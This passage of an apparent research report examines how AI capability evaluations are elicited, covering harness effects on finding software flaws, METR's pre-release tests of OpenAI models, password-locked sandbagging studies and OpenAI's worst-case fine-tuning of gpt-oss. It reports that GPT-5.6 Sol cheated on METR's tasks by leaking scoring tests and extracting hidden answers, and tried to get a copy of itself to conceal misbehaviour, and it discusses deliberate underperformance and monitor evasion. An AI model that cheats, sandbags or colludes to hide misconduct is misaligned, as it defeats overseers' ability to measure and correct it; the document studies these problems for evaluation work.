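Semgrep and Vidoc provide the most useful comparison because they used the same two models on the same files. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs with Semgrep's plain prompt, but found it in all three runs in Vidoc's harness. If the harness had made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in Vidoc's runs would have been 1 in 165. The model itself planned how to divide the file, so Vidoc gave no hint about where in it to look.

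A Vidoc run involves much more work than a single prompt, however. In the FreeBSD case, the model divided the file into 42 parts, which gave it 42 chances to report a flaw. Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms came with the right answer. Semgrep's scoring was also stricter. On the FreeBSD file, Opus named the right function in seven of eight runs, but each time it blamed a different function first. Even Vidoc's harness gave only partial results on two other flaws Mythos had found, in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

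David and Gervais had the least encouraging results for other models. They gave each model three attempts at each of six flaws. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Usually the model settled early on another plausible flaw in the same file, which counted as a failure even if that flaw was real. Unlike Mythos, these models couldn't run the programs to test their ideas. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the model identifier in their methods section contains the date May 2025 and appears to belong to the much older Claude Opus 4. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what the models available just before Mythos could do.

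Narrowing the search can help considerably. Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw every time Fort showed it the function containing it, but missed it in all three of David and Gervais's attempts with the whole file.

### False alarms and the full search

A model that can find flaws in faulty code must also recognize when the code has been fixed. A critic gave one of Fort's models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on the repaired code, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs. Some of them would evidently have reported the flaw whether or not it was there.

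Fort's scanner raised far fewer false alarms about the repaired flaw. Its six models, three of which were also in the first test, raised one in 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, had raised a false alarm in all three of its runs in the first test but raised none with the scanner. The repeated reviews probably helped, so testing with a poor harness can underestimate a model's ability to reject false findings as well as its ability to find real flaws.

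None of the tests in the table required the model to find the right file, which can be expensive in a large codebase. Vidoc's scans cost up to $30 per file, and Fort counted about 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, so scanning them all at that price would cost about $1 million. Anthropic avoided such costs by having the model rank the files first.

Fort ran the cheap scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest current model at the time. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic reviews, and Fort examined the top 30 or 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, previously unreported bugs, including one about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team had yet to judge. All of Fort's scans and tests together cost less than $100. These discoveries are better evidence than any rediscovery, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. But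 Fort's tests don't show whether the Mythos flaw would have ranked among the few dozen candidates Fort examined, and Fort says the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's own more complex findings.

### Two readings of the evidence

Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". On this reading, Mythos mainly showed what a company can find by spending heavily on a sensible search, and older models could have found many of the same flaws with the same spending and search. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier cites AISLE's work as a reason to doubt how much of an advance the new models are.

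Semgrep interprets the same evidence differently. Recognising a flaw that someone else has found is far easier than discovering it, and a team that knows the answer can keep adjusting its prompts until a model gives it. None of these tests showed an older model finding the OpenBSD flaw by searching the whole system. Anthropic's crash test also supports this interpretation, since Mythos caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of runs.

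The same number of runs costs more with Mythos than with Opus 4.6, though. Fort estimates that Mythos cost five times as much per token, so the price of one Mythos run at each entry point might have covered about five Opus runs. Carlini and colleagues don't report whether those extra runs would have closed the gap. Spending another $20,000 on OpenBSD with Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold would be a fair test of the first reading.

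All four companies have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep sell systems they want customers to value more than access to a particular model, and Anthropic sells the model. On the evidence so far, the first reading seems mostly right about the FreeBSD flaw and unproven for the subtler ones. It is much weaker on exploitation. Vidoc didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's full attack, Fort tested only written reasoning about exploitation, and modest differences in spending can't easily explain a gap as large as the 181 to 2 result on Firefox.

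### Flaws that nobody had published

A later experiment avoided the problem of known answers. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a real company's code whose flaws were not yet public. They didn't include Mythos. For four models, they also varied the instructions and added a map of the code showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters. These are the average numbers of confirmed security flaws per run:

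| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde mainly compare the first and last columns. When they weighted flaws by severity, the fuller set-up improved the result by 86% for Gemma, the smallest model, and by 2% for GPT-5.5. They suggest that the weaker models had been under-elicited, because their reviews with the minimal prompt were shallow and ended early.

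The detailed prompt alone (middle column) more than doubled GLM-5.1's count and cut GPT-5.5's lead from about 50 flaws to 15, but adding the code map removed most of that gain. GLM-5.1 also cost about five times as much per run with the detailed prompt as with the minimal one, and its share of false or unconfirmed reports rose from 13% to 28%. Each average comes from only two runs, and a model's count could change by a third from one run to the next, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

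The 24 combinations of model and harness found 265 flaws in total, and the best combination found 60% of them over two runs. About one flaw in seven was found by only one model. A company that tested a single model in a single harness would have missed at least 40% of the 265 flaws.

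## METR's tests of unreleased models, from o1-preview to GPT-5.6 Sol

The researchers who retested models on hacking challenges and old software flaws mostly used public models, so they could keep improving their set-ups for as long as they liked. An outside evaluator of an unreleased model has to work with whatever the developer provides and usually finish before the release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developers. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies supply access and tokens. In its 2024 guidelines, METR assumed that a small team would have about a month, but it had two weeks to test OpenAI's o1-preview that September.

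### Two weeks with o1-preview

OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, so they behaved differently from the models METR had designed its scaffolds for. According to the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a report on the models' safety tests, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI published the results three days later.

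With METR's baseline scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It struggled to use its tools and respond to failed commands, but it seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, planning and suggesting corrections. METR therefore built a scaffold in which the o1 models advised other models, and the agent chose among several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well on these tasks as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did with the baseline scaffold.

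This comparison somewhat favours o1-preview, because METR had adapted the scaffold to it and not to Sonnet. But the same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they were not a general improvement. Some of o1-preview's performance may also be due to the models it was advising.

METR also tried the adapted agent on seven difficult AI research tasks. It made real progress on two and did somewhat worse overall than the best public model, but the speed of OpenAI's interface made the comparison imprecise.

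When access ended, METR thought only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected more computing time or a little fine-tuning to improve the results. METR's own guidelines require it to declare that it knows of no easy way to get much more out of a model. It couldn't declare this, because a small amount of work had just produced a large gain. METR reported that the o1 models did not exceed the best public model in its tests, but it could not confidently set an upper bound on their abilities.

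The version of the model also affected scores. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, with 12 attempts at each challenge, a near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. An evaluator who receives an early version may therefore underrate the released model, even with a perfect scaffold.

### How to read 70% spurious failures

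METR met the same problem with the full o1. According to the system card OpenAI (2024) published that December, METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during development. The checkpoint did worse than a public model when run with the baseline scaffold. With a slightly adapted scaffold that chose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the baseline scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per attempt. It also solved a reasoning task in which the agent has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment, which no public model had done in METR's tests.

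METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious and had fixable causes. For example, the agent often used its tools incorrectly. METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so it couldn't easily match them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, drew a stronger conclusion in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He argued that if 70% of the failures were essentially spurious, removing even some of them would greatly improve performance, and that failures caused by an unfamiliar tool format should be very easy to fix. He thought o1, especially the more powerful "pro" version, might soon perform as well as people with four hours or more. His larger worry was that tests of this kind would systematically underrate new models, and that a company might release one without realising it belonged in a higher risk category.

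A METR researcher replied that its criteria for "spurious" were fairly broad and covered many problems that small changes to the scaffold would not fix. In experiments with earlier models, about half of the spurious failures had been easy to fix. The researcher also corrected Mowshowitz's assumption that METR had tested the released o1, but broadly agreed about the danger of underestimates. Scaffolds such as AIDE had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release, and the researcher expected similar gains for o1.

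To see how much the two readings differ, suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs and fails in 60%. If 70% of the failures are spurious, they make up 42% of all runs. If testers fixed all of these and the agent then succeeded every time, its score would rise to 82%. But if testers could easily fix only half of them, and the agent succeeded in half of those reruns, its score would rise to 50.5%. That is still about a quarter more successes than the test recorded, so the reply weakens Mowshowitz's estimate of o1 but doesn't remove the reason for concern.

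Part of the disagreement may come from the word "easy". METR's guidelines count a bad habit as spurious. A tester who can fine-tune the model can easily remove the habit, but one who can only change the scaffold may be unable to.

OpenAI's own hacking results for o1 also looked suspiciously low. The new model solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate and 13% of the professional, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which under METR's guidelines would be a reason to do more elicitation on o1. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI's low-risk ratings for o1's hacking and autonomy had the same problem as METR's scores.

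OpenAI also changed its figures for o1-preview. It had reported a collegiate score of 0% in September and now reported 25%, which it attributed to an updated test method. It described the differences from the earlier results as slight, but they would have mattered for a model at the edge of a risk threshold.

METR continued to treat the o1 models differently in its later measurements of time horizons, using a slightly modified scaffold with o1 and o1-preview and its standard scaffold with most models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. These results don't show whether Mowshowitz's guess of four hours was right, because a 50% time horizon is a different measure from the time people would need to match the agent's overall score.

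### Assurances from the developer

By August 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI was providing some of what had been missing. It let METR see the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that only the developer could know. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that GPT-5's scores and the results of this review were not misleading.

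METR kept the exact wording of the checklist out of its public report. METR's Lucas Sato said in an online discussion that it had also removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. The redactions made it harder for readers to judge how much to rely on the checklist.

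METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances for the next model it evaluated, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. In METR's report, the ones that bear most directly on elicitation are:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
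- OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

The second assurance addresses the problem METR had with o1, when it was guessing at tool formats that OpenAI's engineers knew. Providing it takes the developer very little effort and might save an evaluator weeks. But a developer can share only what it has found, so OpenAI's answer could still be true if there were gains that nobody there had looked for. METR did not independently verify any of the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

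METR's access had improved a good deal since o1-preview, but the evaluation still took only two weeks, and METR lost part of that time to a bug. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November, it learned that the second checkpoint was the final version. A day later, it learned that the bug might have affected this version's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

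METR used the time to test specific ways in which it might have underrated the model:

| What METR counted | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Successful cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Faulty tasks removed and cheating counted as success | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the horizon was below one hour, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. METR also reviewed 81 records that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. An automated monitor flagged seven runs, but human reviewers found that all were false alarms. This kind of monitor caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed some real ones.

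This replaces a general worry about hidden ability with several specific explanations, each with an estimate of how much it could change the score, though it doesn't prove an upper bound. METR could then argue that even a five-hour horizon was far from dangerous for the risks it was considering, which were a large acceleration of AI research and models surviving on their own outside human control. It had no comparable argument for o1-preview.

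METR also added a margin for future models. It extrapolated from past progress and, using a result near the top of the range, projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then based its safety argument on a more cautious limit of 20 hours. This margin covers ordinary progress over six months, but not a breakthrough that departs from the trend.

### Which access prevents which error

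*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between developers giving outside evaluators more access to a model, more information about it and more time to test it. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

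This scheme helps to explain METR's difficulties, because each kind of access guards against a different mistake:

| Possible mistake | What helps | In METR's tests |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal looks like inability | A version without refusals | OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Deliberate underperformance looks like inability | Visible reasoning | METR used it for GPT-5 and later OpenAI models |
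| The scaffold doesn't suit the model | Information about training and tools | METR lacked it for o1 |
| A bug lowers the score | Time to investigate and rerun | A late bug warning interrupted the Codex-Max evaluation |
| An ability appears only after some training | Fine-tuning | METR thought it could improve o1-preview's results |

More access of one kind doesn't make up for a shortage of another. A month of testing won't remove a refusal that OpenAI has trained into the model, and a version without refusals will still fail if the scaffold sends it tools in the wrong format. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and context can also correct scores that are too high, because evaluators can rerun tests that gave surprising results.

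Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. They consider the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. The middle level, grey-box access with substantial information, is for releases with large gains in ability. They suggest the highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They found that evaluators often get days instead of weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

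Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with a model that never refuses could misuse it or let someone steal access to it, and hosting evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that technical controls, contracts and practices from other industries could probably keep these risks manageable. Attackers have already targeted METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

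### A score between 11 and 270 hours

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose ARC-AGI-3 score later tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). Together, these dealt with most of the problems METR had faced with o1. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR still had black-box access, because it does not list fine-tuning or access to the model's internals among what it was given.

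The tests still didn't produce a usable score, because the model cheated too often. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's scoring tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

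| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. This method puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But it can underrate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that strongly affected the estimate.

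Estimates this far apart can come from a fairly small number of tasks. In the curve for time horizons, a success rate of P on tasks that take people t hours implies a horizon of:

h = t × (P / (1 − P))^(1/b)

METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply that b is about 0.8. At that value, a 45% success rate on 16-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 12 hours, and a 90% success rate gives about 250 hours. This is a simplification, because METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, but it shows why the treatment of cheating on long tasks affects the horizon so much. Transformer reports that the longest tasks take people about a day. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the tasks METR tested, and METR does not consider its tasks reliable in that range.

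Cheating had much less effect on METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found 14 cases in 385 runs, and counting them as successes raised the model's time horizon by about 40%, whereas counting cheating as success for GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its horizon by more than 20.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the highest risk threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is least useful when a model departs from it, and OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model whose scores it supplied.

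METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. A tester with more time could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the affected tasks. That would be elicitation too, because the aim would be to learn what the model can do when it attempts the task as intended.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

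### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had questions about GPT-5.6 Sol that better test software could not have answered. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would want to know whether training had made it better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't establish this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

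METR had already begun to work more closely with developers. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, according to METR's list of updates.

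In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compares the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each organisation's work. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

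Evaluators with this kind of access could avoid several of the problems METR had during its short visits. They could ask an engineer about a tool format instead of inferring it from failed runs. They might hear about a bug in a checkpoint in time to repeat the tests. They might see how the company's own researchers use a model in the months before its release, and compare those results with the official scores. Most importantly, they could check some of the assurances that METR had to take on trust, such as whether the company had shared its best elicitation techniques.

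These are possibilities, and much depends on what each company lets its evaluators see. An evaluator with access to documents and staff may still lack the computing time to run a large test or permission to fine-tune the model. OpenAI's right to request a delay could also matter, because a finding that testers had underrated a model is most useful before release, when the company can still strengthen its safeguards.

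## Fine-tuning as an upper bound in password-locked models and gpt-oss

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with prompts and scaffolds. Testers who can also fine-tune a model can make a stronger argument. If skilled people train a model hard for a task and it still fails, others with similar means probably can't make it succeed. Researchers have tested this argument on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. OpenAI relied on the argument when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

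### What the argument assumes

The most detailed account of this reasoning is Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. In such a test, a company chooses a harm it wants to rule out and finds practice tasks that resemble it. It gets the best performance it can on those tasks and then estimates how much harm the model could do in real use. The estimate is an upper bound only if several things are true:

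1. The testers have at least as much skill, time and computing power as the people they stand in for.
2. They have enough good training data.
3. The training rewards better performance, and the model improves in response.
4. A model that fails the practice tasks would also fail at the real thing.
5. Nobody later finds a method that works much better.

Redwood Research judges effort by comparing the labour and skill of the evaluators with those of the people who might misuse the model. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled, but the same team would be a poor stand-in for a government.

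Even a company that puts enough effort into fine-tuning may have too little data. A company with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five. If a bad habit lowers the model's score on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half. The training would then never correct the habit, and the company would mistake the low score for a lack of ability.

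Training on good human demonstrations can also teach a model the wrong method, because the way people work may not be the way the model works best. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy those people might well do worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding the model's own good attempts, but it can only reward solutions that the model finds and the graders recognise.

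The practice tasks are often easier parts of the dangerous activity. This supports the argument, because a model that fails at a necessary part will presumably fail at the whole. The premise about later methods is the hardest to defend, particularly for a model whose weights are public.

A model might do worse in a test than in ordinary use, perhaps because it is reluctant to help with anything harmful, or because it writes what a person would write in reply. A company can train a version that never refuses, but it then has to argue that this training removed every likely cause of a low score. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

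### Models with a password

Testers normally can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out a model's full ability, because they don't know what that ability is. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability they had already measured. They trained a model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this password-locked model without the password and compared its new score with the score it had reached with the password.

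The main tasks were coding problems, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks they imitated a weak model with 1 billion.

On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because the model can learn less from a single-letter answer than from a page of working, and can memorise it more easily. For explanations of coding mistakes, the score stayed well below what the model achieved with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues think the model probably couldn't imitate those demonstrations well.

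Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, although results on MMLU varied by subject. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. A tester therefore can't safely assume that training a model on harmless questions will reveal any dangerous ability it is hiding.

The quality of demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it outperformed Llama but often stayed far below its full ability, and adding more of these answers didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Any tester has the same problem when the model being tested is better than the available teachers.

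They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. One version ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating one that rarely solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reward.

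Suppose the model's chance of a correct answer is 1 in 10,000. The chance that a round of 640 answers contains a correct one is 1 − 0.9999^640, or about 6%. In most rounds the model would train on 64 wrong answers. If the score stays flat, a tester can't tell from this alone whether the model lacks the ability or never produced an answer worth rewarding.

The researchers added these locks at the end of training, which might have made them easier to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models (18 million parameters) that learned simple number puzzles. Models that had the lock from the start of training could also be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as much data.

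The results support the premise about data, at least where good demonstrations exist. They are much weaker evidence about the limits of fine-tuning, because the model always showed the hidden ability as soon as it received the password. Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly leave out gains from tools, scaffolds and training runs large enough to teach a model something new. Redwood Research makes the related point that an experiment like this can only show whether elicitation recovers a level of performance that someone has already observed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that a model that underperforms on purpose may be harder to unlock than a password-locked one.

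### Harder locks and conflicting results

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing whenever the password is missing. They then compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability, but steering didn't. On coding problems, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

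Le and colleagues then trained eleven password-locked models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how much of the hidden ability each method recovered:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% with the password and 82% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 72 of the 80 percentage points lost to locking, or 90%. For each of the eleven models, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the loss on average. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better after fine-tuning than with the password.

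Steering later worked too. Earlier researchers had pushed the model's internal activity in a promising direction. Le and colleagues instead set it to the value it has when the model answers properly, and recovered 94% to 101%. Their method needs only two to five pairs of examples, but the pairs must show the model both at its best and when locked, and a tester may have no examples of a model at its best. Steering had seemed to fail in 2025 but worked in 2026 on the same kind of model, including some that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The premise that no later method will do better can evidently fail within a year or so.

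Fine-tuning, however, recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability in a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves. With the password, the same model scored within 4 points of the original. A tester who relied on fine-tuning would have wrongly reported that the model lacked most of this ability.

A second follow-up found nearly the reverse. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. There is a "base" and an "instruct" version of each, and the instruct version has had extra training to follow instructions. These are the models' accuracies after each method, averaged over five runs for the methods that involve training:

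| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adjusting a few selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

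Fine-tuning did well on the circuit-broken base model but badly on the password-locked models, where Le and colleagues had found it almost perfect. Anyone who relied on full fine-tuning would have underestimated the password-locked instruct model by more than 30 points. Putting five examples in the prompt would have avoided most of that error with almost no effort.

The training data may explain much of this. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, but Le and colleagues report that the released models had learned to hide answers to a different test, about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that training on a subject the lock doesn't cover does little to unlock the model. The results were also unstable. Fine-tuning the whole password-locked base model gave 28% accuracy with a spread of 17 points between runs, so a single run could have given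 almost any result from very poor to fairly good.

The 18% score was at least a warning sign, because it is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Something other than ignorance must have been lowering it. Under METR's guidelines, testers should look for this kind of anomaly. But a model that has learned to imitate a weaker one, as Greenblatt and colleagues' models had, would get a believable low score.

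A tester can also overestimate how much ability has been recovered. Le and colleagues tried their steering method on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

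The two follow-ups show that one failed training run is weak evidence for an upper bound on a model's capability. A tester would have to repeat the training, use data close to the dangerous task, and check that no low-effort method does better. Fine-tuning is still the natural place to start, because METR found in 2024 that basic post-training improved performance far more than scaffolding did.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

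OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated misuse by counting how many unsafe requests the released model refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal counts give little information about what happens after someone trains the refusals away. So before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking.

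OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few attackers could match that, so the premise that the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would was unusually strong. Meta had done much less for Llama 3 405B a year earlier.

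The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, without lowering its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version practised with a web browser on a mixture of public, private and artificial data, and the hacking version practised in a command-line environment on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. OpenAI published only a general description of the methods and kept the trained versions private.

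Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the capability level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Training clearly raised the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own four tests, the trained version scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still scored below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill.

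Training barely improved hacking performance. The score on professional-level CTFs rose slightly, by an amount chance could explain, and ended 3 points below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without help. The researchers also tried having the model imitate successful attempts and using a scaffold that chose among several possible actions at each step. Neither added more than 4 points.

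More attempts would have raised the model's scores, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. Like Wei and colleagues, they note that repeated attempts are more realistic offline than on a live system.

### How firm the two results are

The biology result is more convincing than the hacking result. Biology scores rose during training, so the training was working, but the model still didn't pull ahead of o3. Hacking scores barely moved, which could mean that the model was near its limit or that this kind of training was a poor way to improve it.

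Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too soon. They argue that the model had already been trained extensively in these general skills, so more practice at hacking was unlikely to help.

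These are plausible reasons, but under METR's guidelines some of the same weaknesses would count as spurious if a little more work could fix them. The scaffold was also simple. Wallace and colleagues didn't try dividing the work among several agents, though they acknowledge that this had improved hacking performance in other studies. That is a significant omission, given the large gains that Palisade and others got from better agents.

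OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the biology tests as a search for the model's upper limit, but says the professional CTF scores are probably lower bounds.

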